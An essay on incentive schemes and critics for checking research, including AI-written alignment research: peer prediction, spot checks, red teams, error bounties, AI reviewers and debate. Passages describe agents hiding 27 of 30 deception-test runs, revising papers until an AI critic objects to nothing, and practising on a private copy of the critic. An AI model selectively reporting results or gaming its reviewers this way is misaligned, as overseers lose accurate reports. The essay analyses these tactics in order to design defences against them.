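Suppose Ana's impression is unfavourable. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the paper is correct falls from 50% to 21%, and the chance that Ben likes it is 0.21 × 0.85 + 0.79 × 0.45, or 54%. If her impression had been favourable, that second chance would be 71%. Ben is more likely than not to like the paper in both cases, so rewarding Ana for agreeing with him would lead her to call it sound whatever she thought.

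Under peer prediction, Ana reports only "sound" or "unsound". The organiser, who knows the percentages from past reviews, converts "sound" into a 71% forecast that Ben will say "sound", and "unsound" into a 54% forecast. When Ben's report arrives, the organiser scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. With the Brier score, where lower is better, Ana can expect these losses if Ben is honest:

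| Ana's impression | She reports "sound" | She reports "unsound" |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.205 | 0.236 |
| Unfavourable | 0.280 | 0.249 |

Honesty is the better choice in both rows. Ana doesn't have to calculate anything, but she does have to trust the organiser's percentages. Miller and colleagues prove more generally that honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium as long as different impressions imply different forecasts of the other reviewer's report. This means that if the other reviewers report honestly, no reviewer can do better by doing otherwise.

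Ana gains little from reading the paper, though. Her expected loss is 0.231 if she skips it and reports "sound", and averages 0.220 if she reads it and reports honestly. Miller and colleagues point out that an organiser can multiply all the scores until reading is worth the effort. For a careful two-day reading to be worthwhile, one Brier point would have to be worth about 185 days of work to Ana, and the gap between her best and worst possible scores on a single paper would then be worth 78 days.

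Even when peer prediction works, Ana's endorsement is only as informative as her impression, which in this example has a likelihood ratio of 85/45, or about 1.9. Peer prediction can stop her from misreporting what she thinks or skipping the reading, but it can't help her notice an error she would otherwise miss.

### Adaptations to academic review

A new journal or field has no past reviews from which to calculate the percentages. Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson (2013), in *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes*, instead assume that all reviewers start with the same expectations about a manuscript. If reviewers know nothing in advance and score papers from 0 to 4, the method treats a score of 3 as a forecast that a colleague has a 2/6 chance of giving a 3 and a 1/6 chance of giving each other score. With a suitable scoring rule, a reviewer then earns one point for every colleague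 who gives the same score. Rewarding agreement is safe in this special case because a reviewer with no other information should treat their own opinion as the best guide to everyone else's.

Carvalho and colleagues prove that each reviewer gets the best expected score by being honest, provided that reviewers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, care only about the score and can't influence one another. They also conclude that many honest reviews will reveal a paper's true quality. But they define quality as the distribution from which honest reviews are drawn, which assumes that most reviewers don't share a mistake.

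The method was tested on 150 online workers, who judged the grammar, clarity and relevance of three short texts, two of them extracts from poems with deliberate misspellings. Five professors and tutors supplied the reference scores. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average error across the nine judgements was 0.51 for workers with no bonus, 0.44 for workers with a bonus for agreement, and 0.38 for workers who had the same bonus and also read that researchers had shown honesty to be the best strategy. Few of the differences on individual judgements were statistically significant. No group received a bonus that didn't depend on agreement, so the money alone could explain some of the improvement. Spotting misspellings is also very different from judging an argument about AI scheming.

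*Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (Srinivasan and Morgenstern, 2021) combines peer prediction with an auction that pays for it. Authors bid for a limited number of review slots, using credits that researchers earn by reviewing. Each winner pays the highest losing bid.

At least three reviewers score each paper on criteria such as clarity, reproducibility, correctness and contribution, starting with the easiest to judge. For each criterion, a reviewer predicts a second reviewer's score, sees the third reviewer's score and updates the prediction. Reviewers earn credits for accurate predictions. A reviewer also earns credits when a colleague predicts that reviewer's score more accurately after seeing the third reviewer's score.

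The criteria are ordered to discourage superficial reviews. If reviewers' correctness scores just repeat their clarity scores, a colleague who has seen the clarity scores can already predict the correctness scores. That prediction can't be improved, so the correctness scores earn nothing extra. Srinivasan and Morgenstern prove that honest, careful reviewing is an equilibrium and can earn reviewers more than an equilibrium in which nobody makes any effort. The proof assumes that reviewers have accurate, shared expectations about one another's scores and no conflicts of interest. They describe the scheme as a theoretical foundation and did not test it on reviewers.

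### When the shared signal is fluency

This version of the Ana and Ben example differs from the original in one way. Half of the papers are fluent, and fluency is unrelated to correctness. Reviewers get a favourable impression of 85% of the fluent papers and 45% of the others.

Every number in the table of losses stays the same. The other reviewer still has a 71% chance of a favourable impression if the first reviewer has one and a 54% chance if not, and honest reporting still gives the best expected score. But correct and incorrect papers now have the same 65% chance of an endorsement, so the likelihood ratio falls from 1.9 to 1. The organiser can't detect this because the scheme uses only the reviewers' reports, which follow the same pattern in both cases.

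A reviewer who notices what the others miss does even worse. Suppose Ana finds a subtle fatal error in a fluent paper and puts the chance that Ben will endorse it at 80%. If she reports "unsound", the organiser enters a forecast of 54% for her, and her expected loss is 0.230. If she reports "sound", the forecast is 71%, closer to her own 80%, and her expected loss is 0.168. The scheme therefore rewards her for endorsing a paper she knows is wrong. This would matter most for the errors that Bowkis and colleagues worry about, which human reviewers don't think to look for.

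Miller and colleagues recognise this problem. They compare such a reviewer to a yes-man, who has an opinion about a plan and also knows what the boss will think of it. They propose asking about each dimension separately, so that no reviewer has relevant knowledge left unreported. An organiser could ask reviewers to rate fluency and correctness separately, but would have to know in advance which features of a paper mislead people. The organiser won't know to ask about a mistaken assumption that is common in the field.

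*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using language models for research in economic theory, describes the extreme case, in which a reviewer's own impression is unrelated to the peer report that determines the score. The reviewer then does at least as well by always giving the same report as by reporting honestly. The internal reviewer in one of the paper's three AI-assisted methods rejected that method's attempt to use peer prediction to get honest grades.

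### Endorsing without reading

Honest reporting is one equilibrium among several. If Ana expects Ben to endorse everything, her best response is to endorse everything too, and neither needs to read the papers. They can do this without conspiring, because "sound" is an obvious answer.

Later designs make endorsing everything less attractive by subtracting the agreement that would occur by chance. In a common version, two reviewers earn a point for agreeing about the same paper, minus the rate at which their reports on different papers agree. Reviewers who endorse everything always agree about different papers too, so they earn nothing. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) calls a mechanism informed-truthful if honesty is an equilibrium, no other set of strategies scores higher, and reports unrelated to what reviewers think score strictly lower.

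The next table applies both designs to the original example, in which careful reading does reveal something about correctness. In the fluency row, half the papers are fluent, and everyone can tell which at a glance.

| What every reviewer does | Average loss in the original design (lower is better) | Average reward with chance agreement subtracted (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully and reports honestly | 0.22 | 0.08 |
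| Endorses the fluent papers | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Endorses everything | 0.08 | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 0.29 | 0 |

In the original design, reviewers score highest by endorsing everything. Subtracting chance agreement fixes that, but reviewers then score about six times as high by judging fluency as by reading carefully, because people agree much more about what is fluent than about what is correct.

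Miller and colleagues suggest taking each reviewer's reward out of another reviewer's, so that a group can't gain points by colluding. If reviewers all endorsed everything without reading it, they would gain no points but would still save time.

The survey *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 experiment in which Gao, Mao and colleagues ran a very simple peer-prediction game and showed the players what each combination of reports would pay. The players soon settled on an untruthful equilibrium that paid more, and people with no incentive to be truthful were more honest. Telling the truth took no effort in that game, so the experiment didn't test whether peer prediction makes people work harder. Other experiments have found truthful reporting. The survey also discusses a 2020 attempt to use peer prediction for long-term forecasting, which is closer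 to the problem endorsers face, and finds the evidence unconvincing.

### Peer prediction compared with spot checks

Sometimes an organiser can afford trusted judgements on only a few papers. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) found in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that using peer prediction to score endorsers on the remaining papers can be worse than paying them a flat fee for those papers.

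Gao and colleagues use the example of students who grade one another's essays. A student can put effort into judging an essay's quality, or can glance at something like its length or formatting with no effort. In the simplest version of the model, the effortless signal is unrelated to quality and all students see it identically. Gao and colleagues prove that any mechanism that works without prior knowledge of how the signals are distributed will, in some settings, leave everyone better off reporting the effortless signal. Such a mechanism has no information about which signal the organiser wants.

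They then compare how often a teaching assistant has to check an essay under each scheme. In an invented example, careful grading costs a student 2 points of effort, and a check pays a careful student 10 points more than a careless one. With a flat fee for unchecked essays, careful grading is worthwhile if *p*, the chance of a check, satisfies

10*p* ≥ 2

so the assistant has to check 20% of the essays. Now suppose that peer prediction pays students 3 points more on an unchecked essay if they all report its formatting than if they all grade honestly. For honest grading to pay as well, the checks must also make up for those points:

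10*p* ≥ 2 + 3(1 − *p*)

The minimum rises to 38%. Checking could instead discourage students from joining the careless majority, but this needs at least as many checks if a lone careful grader also gives up at least 3 points by disagreeing with everyone else.

The flat fee also makes careful grading each student's best choice, whatever the others do. Peer prediction lacks this guarantee because it rewards students for doing what they expect the others to do.

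The comparison requires that, if careful grading took no effort and nobody checked any essays, reporting the low-effort signal would be an equilibrium that everyone preferred to honesty. Gao and colleagues show that, under fairly natural assumptions, this condition holds for every mechanism they knew of that needs no prior knowledge of the signals. The theorem doesn't cover Miller and colleagues' method, which does need such knowledge, but the fluency row shows a similar weakness.

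In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reply that the result depends on three restrictive assumptions. The model calculates a reviewer's pay by adding up separate payments for each essay, although a tournament that ranks reviewers usually motivates them for less money. It fixes the size of the payments, although an organiser could check less often and pay more for each check. It also assumes that reviewers who make no effort agree perfectly. Xu and colleagues argue that this last assumption more or less presupposes that peer prediction is useless.

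Their own simulations use 50 workers whose errors are independent. When the workers made a moderate effort, the simplest peer-prediction schemes motivated them better than checking 60% of the tasks would have. The schemes did poorly when everyone made little effort, because each worker's score then depended on careless colleagues.

Xu and colleagues concede that reviewers could agree by relying on the same easily judged signal, and that this remains a potentially very strong objection. They give the example of people who label a language model's answers and find it much easier to judge whether an answer sounds authoritative than whether it is true. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether reviewers' mistakes are independent, and there are signs that in AI research they are not. The annotators in ForeSci and the experts who compared pairs of research ideas mostly agreed among themselves,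 but their judgements barely predicted the outcomes. A peer-prediction scheme would probably have rewarded both groups well because of that agreement.

If an organiser can check any claims, it seems better to spend the money on random checks and pay a flat fee for the rest. But a trusted check needs someone who can tell whether the claim is true. For a purely conceptual claim, a senior researcher's verdict may be just another opinion influenced by the same fluent argument.

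### Endorsing a claim that nobody can test yet

An endorser can still be precise about a claim that has no outcome yet by separating what they checked from what they believe. They may have confirmed that the conclusion follows from the stated premises, or that the cited experiments found what the author says they found. Others can verify either statement now. The endorser should give their confidence in the premises separately, as a probability, though nobody can score it yet.

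The endorser can also forecast the claim's testable consequences. Take the claim that models with hidden objectives usually reveal them in their written reasoning. Suppose another team plans to train ten models with hidden objectives and see whether a monitor that reads their reasoning catches at least eight. An endorser might publish these numbers:

| | Probability |
|---|---|
| The claim is true | 60% |
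| The monitor catches at least eight, if the claim is true | 80% |
| The monitor catches at least eight, if the claim is false | 40% |
| The monitor catches at least eight, overall | 64% |

Suppose an endorser is 60% confident in a claim, and thinks a monitor has an 80% chance of succeeding if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false. Their overall forecast that the monitor will succeed is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 64%, which the organiser can score when the experiment ends. By giving these estimates, the endorser also commits to raising their confidence in the claim to 75% if the monitor succeeds and lowering it to 33% if it fails.

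A good score on the 64% forecast doesn't show that the endorser understands how the experiment bears on the claim. A colleague who considers the experiment irrelevant could make the same forecast by giving the result a 64% chance whether the claim is true or false. The outcome of this one experiment can't show which of them is right about its relevance, so the endorser should publish all four numbers and the reasons for them. Readers who think that planted objectives differ too much from natural ones can then substitute their own numbers.

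People may also disagree about whether a prediction came true. *Proof of principle for a self-governing prediction and forecasting reward algorithm* (Gonzalez-Hernandez, Marino and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated contest in which the experts vote on each outcome. The rewards are larger when forecasts differ widely and the experts agree about the result, so trivial or vaguely worded predictions earn little. Simulated experts sometimes rejected results that surprised them. The group still moved towards the truth if the rewards mattered enough and this bias stayed below a threshold, but in the model, people who believe the true theory are assumed to make better forecasts. Naming an outside judge before the experiment begins is simpler.

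Some claims cannot be tested, even through their consequences, before a decision depends on them. For these claims, an endorser can only state what they checked, how confident they are and what would change their mind. If several reviewers endorse such a claim, an organiser can publish the number but should present it only as a measure of agreement.

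## Critics assigned to find errors

Reviewers who agree about an argument may all have missed the same flaw. An organiser can guard against this by assigning a critic to look only for errors. The critic submits specific objections, and the endorsement can stand only if the endorser answers those that an adjudicator upholds.

Ordinary reviewers judge whether a paper is convincing, and a fluently written paper can convince them without anyone examining its weakest step. A critic is asked to list the paper's faults. A good impression of the paper isn't enough to do that, so the critic has a reason to examine the code and the data.

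An objection is also often easier to check than to find. Suppose a paper reports that a lie detector for language models works on conversations that were not in its training data. A critic spends two days on the files and discovers that 40 of the 200 test conversations were also in the training set. The endorser can confirm this in ten minutes by comparing two lists. One correct critic can therefore overrule ten mistaken endorsers, whereas peer prediction would have lowered that critic's score for disagreeing.

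### Five critics and one psychology paper

In 2020 the psychologist Nicholas Coles and three co-authors let a paid team look for errors in a manuscript that was ready to submit. The term for such a group, "red team", comes from security exercises in which one side plays the attacker. Lakens and Tiokhin (2020), who helped organise the project, describe it in *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)*.

Twenty-two people expressed interest, and the organisers randomly selected five to cover different kinds of expertise, such as statistics and the reproducibility of code. A random draw makes it harder for authors to choose gentle critics. It also protects authors from managers who dislike a finding and bring in loyal outsiders to discredit it, a practice that a commenter described on *Get your research project reviewed by The Red Team* (2020), a blog post that advertised the project.

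The critics had three weeks and full access to the materials, data and code. Ordinary referees often have only the paper. In an experiment by Luo and colleagues, AI auditors given only the paper could barely tell faulty projects from sound ones.

The organisers paid each critic a flat $200 and donated to charity for every critical error found. They chose a flat fee because they worried that there would be few errors to find, though this worry proved unfounded. They also considered offering co-authorship, but that would have given critics a reason not to report errors that could make the paper unpublishable.

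A bounty alone would be a poor incentive wherever most papers are sound. Suppose a proper search takes three days and the critic finds 70% of fatal errors. If 40% of papers have a fatal error, the critic will collect on 28% of them all, so the bounty has to be worth about 11 days' pay to cover the time. If only 5% have one, it has to be worth about 86 days' pay. A flat fee covers the time whatever the critic finds, but somebody has to check that the critic did the work.

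The psychologist Ruben Arslan ruled on the objections. A colleague had asked him to, partly because he had been sceptical of the colleague's research plans. An adjudicator with that history is unlikely to dismiss objections lightly. Arslan also pays people who find errors in his own work, but there he is both author and judge. In *Bug Bounty Program*, he promises to pay within two months or argue that the bug was not a bug. This arrangement could work for coding errors, which anyone can demonstrate, but it would be a weak safeguard in a dispute about what an experiment means.

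The five critics filed 107 reports, in which Arslan found 18 separate critical issues. Five were major, including an inadequate power analysis (the calculation of how many participants a study needs) and two previously unknown limitations of a key experimental manipulation. The rest included code that didn't reproduce a result. Coles and the co-authors held back the manuscript and started a new study to deal with some of the problems. The donations came to $660, so the whole search cost $1,660.

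Lakens and Tiokhin conclude only that a red team is feasible. No second group reviewed the same paper in the usual way, so we can't tell how many of the 18 issues ordinary referees would have found. We also don't know what the five critics missed.

Coles was also unusually willing to accept criticism. An organiser who can't count on that needs a rule for endorsers. One option is to require endorsers to reply in writing to every objection and let the adjudicator settle any dispute. If the adjudicator upholds an objection to a claim that the work's conclusions depend on, the endorser must withdraw the endorsement, limit it to the claims that survive, or wait until the authors fix the work. The organiser should publish the rejected objections too, because readers may disagree with the ruling.

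### When a critic's silence is evidence

Critics who file 107 reports on one paper are hardly ever literally silent. For a reader, the useful event is that the critic has searched and the adjudicator has upheld no fatal objection. Let *d* be the chance of an upheld fatal objection when the paper is incorrect, and *f* the chance of one when the paper is correct. By Bayes' rule, silence multiplies the odds that the paper is correct by

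likelihood ratio of silence = (1 − *f*) / (1 − *d*)

An upheld objection multiplies the same odds by *f* / *d*. The table applies both formulas to four invented critics and a paper with a 60% prior chance of being correct.

| Critic | *d* | *f* | Chance the paper is correct after silence | After an upheld objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% | 5% | 88% | 9% |
| Weak | 20% | 5% | 64% | 27% |
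| Strong, but reads only half of the papers | 40% | 2.5% | 71% | 9% |
| Strong, but often wrong and still upheld | 80% | 50% | 79% | 48% |

When the weak critic finds no errors, confidence that the paper is correct rises by only four percentage points, even though this critic is as reliable as the strong one on correct papers. If an endorsement mentions "independent critical review" but not how many errors the reviewer usually finds, the review could have come from either kind of critic.

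The lazy critic in the third row differs from the strong one only in motivation. An objection from this critic is just as damaging, because they raise one only after reading the paper. Their silence is much weaker evidence that a paper is sound, because they may not have read it. Critics can therefore build a reputation on their objections alone and still give readers almost no reason to trust the papers they didn't object to.

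In *Get your research project reviewed by The Red Team*, Arslan observes that with his own bounty he probably hears only from people who find errors, while the organisers of the red team would know how many people had looked. An unclaimed bounty might mean that fifty experts searched the code and found no errors or that nobody noticed the offer, and a reader can't tell which.

The organiser can measure *d* with planted errors, as with an auditor's sensitivity, but needs a fair number of them. If a critic finds 14 of 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%, so the likelihood ratio for silence could be anywhere from 1.9 to 8.3, even with no false alarms. The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones, because a critic who catches every arithmetical slip may still be very bad at noticing that a benchmark measures the wrong thing.

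### Dissent as a role

Psychologists studied assigned critics, usually called devil's advocates, long before anyone wanted to check AI research. A devil's advocate is appointed to argue against a plan, whatever they think of it. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments found that people made better decisions after a devil's advocate had criticised an expert's recommendation than after hearing the recommendation alone.

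In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups in which one member sincerely disagreed with groups in which someone was assigned to play devil's advocate. The groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions. In related work, hearing a devil's advocate led people to think of further arguments for the opinion they already held. One explanation is that the audience treats a role-player's objections as a formality and feels that it has considered the other side once it has heard them.

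These experiments measured how dissent affected the thinking of the people who heard it. A critic of research also produces findings that others can check, whatever the critic's motives. The 40 duplicated conversations are in the training set whether the critic is a committed sceptic or an indifferent contractor. Sincerity probably matters more for objections that rest on judgement, such as the objection that a test for scheming would miss a model that knows about the test, because an endorser can dismiss those more easily.

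A critic who privately thinks the paper is fine may also search less thoroughly, since they can fill a report with reasonable minor points and stop. Organisers could recruit people who have already expressed doubts about the work, although such people may be slower to admit that they found nothing.

### Paying for errors in published papers

The ERROR project turns error hunting into regular paid work. The psychologist Malte Elson and colleagues launched it at the University of Bern in February 2024 to check 100 influential papers over four years, mostly in psychology. Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* gives the scheme's original terms:

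| Payment | Swiss francs |
|---|---|
| To the reviewer, for checking a paper | up to 1,000 |
| To the reviewer, as a bonus that rises with the severity of the errors | up to 2,500 |
| To the authors, for answering questions and sharing data | 250 |
| To the authors, if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none | another 250 |

*Cash reward for finding errors in influential articles* (Pesquisa FAPESP) describes a project that pays reviewers at least US$285 even if they find no errors. The largest bonus is for errors that lead to a retraction. Reviewers therefore gain if an error is judged serious, while authors gain if it is judged minor, so neither should make that judgment. The project appoints a third person, called a recommender, for each review.

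A commenter on *The ERROR project* (2025), a blog post based on a letter from Elson, wondered whether authors could plant mistakes and split the bounty with a friend who reports them. Elson and Arslan, who helps run the project, replied that it checks only papers that are already influential and doesn't let authors nominate their own. That is a good defence when a paper takes years to collect citations, but it would be weaker for AI-generated research, because an agent could produce a hundred papers with planted errors in an afternoon.

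ERROR's first review covered a 2018 paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel on how to measure people's ability to stop an action. The paper included a survey of earlier studies, and the reviewer, Russell Poldrack, rechecked 10% of them. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* reports that Poldrack found some miscopied values, a coding mistake in a figure and a few overlooked papers, none of which affected the results. Wessel then had trainees recheck every study in the survey. They found more mistakes but also introduced some new ones. Wessel estimated from a simulation that there was a 96% chance that at least one error remained, according to Nature.

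Poldrack, a highly qualified critic, searched for errors, and the result was favorable to the main conclusion. But a 10% sample provides little evidence about whether there is a single bad entry in the other 90%. Poldrack remarked that the work differed from ordinary peer review because the aim was to check whether Wessel had correctly done what the paper described, not to pick apart the design and interpretation. When a critic with that aim reports no errors, this is evidence that the study was carried out correctly, but much weaker evidence that it was designed well.

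A later review did overturn a conclusion. Eric Hehman and colleagues had reported in 2018 that, after accounting for major demographic factors, only White residents' implicit racial biases were associated with disproportionate police killings of Black people in a region. *Error report for* Hehman et al. (2018) found a major error and called that conclusion unsupported. The project recommended that the authors seek a correction. ERROR (2025) publicly thanked Hehman and his colleagues for opening their work to scrutiny, and other researchers praised their open response.

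Elson wrote in the letter that ERROR had published four full reviews by July 2025, including this one. To reach 100 on schedule, it would then have needed to publish about three a month. Both authors and reviewers had been hard to recruit. By August 2024, authors had agreed to reviews of only 17 of the 134 papers the project had selected. Many never answered, and some no longer had the data. Reviewers must understand the methods, sometimes better than the authors do, and have no conflict of interest. Many qualified reviewers are doctoral students or postdocs, who could damage their careers by criticising someone senior.

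The need for consent also limits what the project can measure. In *ERЯOR*, Elson, Hussey and colleagues say its main goals include robustly estimating how common errors are and determining whether finding them is worth the cost. Authors who expect a clean result are presumably more willing to take part, so errors could be more common in the papers that ERROR does not review.

An organisation that assigns critics to AI-generated alignment research could avoid some of these obstacles. It could make access to the code and logs a condition of endorsement, and an AI author has no influence over anyone's career. But the endorser or the company that wants to deploy the model might, and critics who depend on either for their next job have a reason to keep quiet about errors.

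### AI systems as critics

AI critics are inexpensive and have no career to risk by criticizing a paper, so a major practical question is how many errors they find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI reviewers. These included two commercial review services, Refine.ink and Reviewer3, and several general models, some at more than one setting. The first set of errors was so obvious that the models found nearly all of them. Litvak made the final set harder, partly by deleting information whose absence a careful reader would notice, such as how a paper's main measure was calculated.

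The best system from each of the five suppliers did as follows:

| System | Errors found, out of 100 | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | subscription |

All eleven systems together found 93 of the 100 errors. Litvak is right to be impressed by how much pooling helps, since it caught three quarters of the errors that the best system missed. But the systems' misses were far from independent. If these five alone had missed errors independently, they would have left about two of the 100, but all eleven left seven. Running the same general model three times found no new errors.

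The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration and about whether the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without those statements, the authors might have tried many analyses and reported only the one that worked. No system flagged this. The gap matters for alignment research, where a reader would want to know how many versions of a test the agents ran before they reported a reassuring result.

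Litvak didn't measure false positives. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, of which roughly seven per paper matched a planted error. The others may be real flaws in the original papers or mistakes by the model, and an endorser would have to check them all to find out. A language model also matched the comments to the errors, and Litvak only spot-checked the results. Still, Litvak cites a similar study across eight subject areas in which the best system found 71.6% of the planted errors, so the figure of about 70% doesn't seem specific to the ten psychology papers.

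Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in copies of 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 recent machine learning papers. They put four errors in each altered copy, using four types of error that ranged from subtle to blatant. They also had every AI system review an unaltered copy. The highest detection rate was 71% in astrophysics, for Skepthical, which the researchers built, and 81% in machine learning, for GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions.

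An average like this hides large differences between types of error. The next table gives GPT-5.5's detection rate for each type when it had detailed instructions. It also gives the likelihood ratio for the model reporting no errors, assuming that an incorrect paper contains one error of that type and that the model raises no false alarms.

| Type of planted error | Astrophysics | Ratio | Machine learning | Ratio |
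|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented citation | 18% | 1.2 | 58% | 2.4 |
| Numerical error | 80% | 4.9 | 91% | 11 |
| Mathematical error | 76% | 4.1 | 91% | 11 |
| Other, such as a contradiction between methods and results | 73% | 3.7 | 84% | 6.4 |

When this critic reports no errors, that is good evidence that the numbers in a machine learning paper are consistent, but almost no evidence that an astrophysics paper describes its sources fairly. Skepthical has to retrieve and read the cited papers, and it caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could have downloaded the same papers but never did, and it caught at most 27%. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models had learned the machine learning literature well enough to judge many citations without looking them up, which would explain why retrieval gave no advantage in that field.

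One comparison of instructions bears on whether assigning a critic helps. With a one-sentence request for a referee report, Claude Code found 29% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 34% in machine learning papers. With 978 lines of instructions on what to check and how, it found 61% and 73%. In astrophysics, the agent with the long instructions wrote and ran 21 scripts to test the papers' claims, while the agent with the short request had the same tools but only read each paper and replied. The long instructions contained a good deal of expertise as well as a different task, so the change of task can't account for all of the improvement.

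Two smaller models trained specifically to review papers found fewer than 3% of the errors in either field, so when either one finds no errors, the likelihood ratio in favor of the paper being error-free is at most about 1.03. A reader told only that "an AI reviewer found no errors" would not know whether the reviewer was one of these models.

Zubeldia and colleagues tested errors that have a definite location and answer. They left out missing controls, inadequate experiments and questionable interpretations because these are hard to score. The ratios in the table therefore don't apply to the claim that a set of experiments makes scheming unlikely, and nobody appears to have measured comparable ratios for such claims.

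### Objections that sound right and are wrong

A critic whose job is to find errors may report some that don't exist. A panel of AI judges and some automatic checks found that fewer than 10% of most systems' objections to the unaltered papers were clearly false. But among mathematical objections, pooled over the leading systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections. A mathematical objection tends to look authoritative, so an endorser who defers to it could easily abandon a correct result.

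Even Skepthical, which had one of the lowest rates, raised about seven objections per unaltered paper. Nearly all of them were real or arguable, which again shows that ordinary papers have many small faults. An adjudicator has to decide whether each objection is true and whether it matters.

Even a critic who finds most fatal errors is of little use to an adjudicator who judges objections by how plausible they sound. Suppose 60% of papers are correct, and a critic finds the fatal error in 80% of the incorrect papers but also raises a plausible but mistaken fatal objection to 60% of the correct ones. If the adjudicator upholds 90% of the valid objections and 10% of the mistaken ones, a paper with no upheld objection has an 83% chance of being correct. If the adjudicator can't tell them apart and upholds half of each, the chance is only 64%. Upholding every objection would raise it to 75%,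 but would reject 60% of the correct papers.

Researchers have tried to help the adjudicator by giving the critic an opponent. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do, in the hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose. Early experiments had mixed results. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that a single round of arguments didn't help people answer hard questions about a text they couldn't read in full. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues tested longer debates between people, and judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they consulted one expert who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any arguments.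 The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat a single adviser across their tasks, but that its advantage over no adviser depended on the task. The AI debaters in these experiments were much weaker than current models. In the reading experiments, debaters could also settle many points by quoting the text, which isn't possible in a dispute about whether a future model will scheme.

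### Papers revised until the critic falls silent

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* reported that rhetorical revision alone can change AI reviewers' scores. An agent can try hundreds of such revisions with very little effort. A critic that must name a specific fault should be harder to sway with rhetoric than a reviewer that gives a score out of ten, but an author who can use the same AI critic can still revise a paper until the critic reports no faults.

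When a critic objects to an incorrect paper and the author repairs the work, the research improves before anyone endorses it. But the author may instead delete the sentence that revealed the problem. Suppose a draft says that the agents tried 30 versions of a deception test, and reports only the three on which the model behaved well. A critic objects to the selection, so the author removes the mention of the other 27 versions, and the next draft describes only three tests, all with good results. The error is now an omission, the only kind of error that every system in Litvak's experiment sometimes missed.

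The final paper would be the same if the agents had run only three tests, so a critic who reads only that paper cannot find the fault. The organiser should therefore require authors to deposit every draft along with the logs. Litvak cites evidence that language models are bad at spotting deletions from a document, even when they have both versions. An ordinary file-comparison program finds every deletion, and the critic can then ask about each one. It would also help to give critics a standard list of questions, such as how many versions of the experiment the agents ran and which results they left out. If an author falsely answers "three" to the first question, the critic can use the logs to disprove it.

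Drafts and logs don't help if the agents practised on a private copy of the critic and deposited only the result. The organiser can make this harder by keeping the choice of critic secret until after the deposit, and by including at least one person or model that the authors could not have consulted. Zubeldia and colleagues' list of the risks of using AI reviewers on a large scale includes dependence on a few model providers and authors who exploit known weaknesses. These two risks make each other worse, because an author who learns to get past one widely used critic can get past it wherever it is used.

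## Combining the procedures in one review

Each of the four procedures makes up for some weakness in another. For example, an auditor who checks randomly chosen claims may catch an author who has learned to get past the critic. The procedures can also interfere with each other, so an organiser who uses all four has to choose their order carefully.

### How the procedures help and obstruct one another

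Scoring endorsers' forecasts requires outcomes, which random audits can supply. The SCORE programme planned to score its forecasters by replicating only about 5% of the claims (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020, *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?*). Checking so few saves money but makes scoring slow. If auditors check one endorsed paper in five, an endorser has to endorse 420 papers to have 84 forecasts scored, the number needed in an earlier example to tell skill from luck.

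An organiser might use peer scores during the wait. SCORE rewarded forecasters in an opening survey by comparing their answers with other people's, correcting for the estimated error in those, but it could award prizes for a prediction market only after the replications. For endorsers, though, Gao and colleagues' result favours a flat fee for papers that nobody audits. Members of that team had already combined spot checks with flat rewards for peer grading in a large class over three years, and report that it worked well. An organiser who still wants peer scores could first test them with Xu and colleagues' measure of how much checking a scheme replaces. A score of 1 means the scheme is as good as checking every task, and 0 means it is no better than paying people at random.

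Critics and random auditors find different things. A few random checks will probably miss a single fatal error in a long list of claims, while a good critic starts with the claims that the conclusion depends on. But only the random sample gives an error rate, because critics choose which claims to check.

Blinding conflicts with any step that uses the logs, since they usually show that an agent did the work. But the endorser needs to see the artifacts before signing, because many faults can't be found from the paper alone. The endorser therefore has to judge the paper twice, first blind and then with the artifacts.

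Critics can also disrupt forecasts. If the authors repair a paper after an objection, the auditor tests a different version from the one the endorser first made a forecast about. The endorser should state which version each forecast applies to and make a new forecast for the final version. An endorser who knows that a critic will follow may also read less carefully. Publishing the endorser's first verdict would discourage this, because readers could see how many fatal errors the endorser missed and the critic found.

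### One order of work

Before the review starts, the authors deposit the paper, every draft and the artifacts, and someone else numbers the claims. The review then has seven steps.

| Step | What the organiser records | Who could corrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Blinded first score | Score, provisional verdict, guess about the origin | Authors who hint at the origin in the text |
| 2. Forecast | Probability that the paper would pass an audit, and that named later tests will succeed | An endorser who picks easy events or copies a colleague |
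| 3. Origin and artifacts revealed | Statement on AI use, files released, any change of verdict and the reason for it | Authors who deposit incomplete or edited logs |
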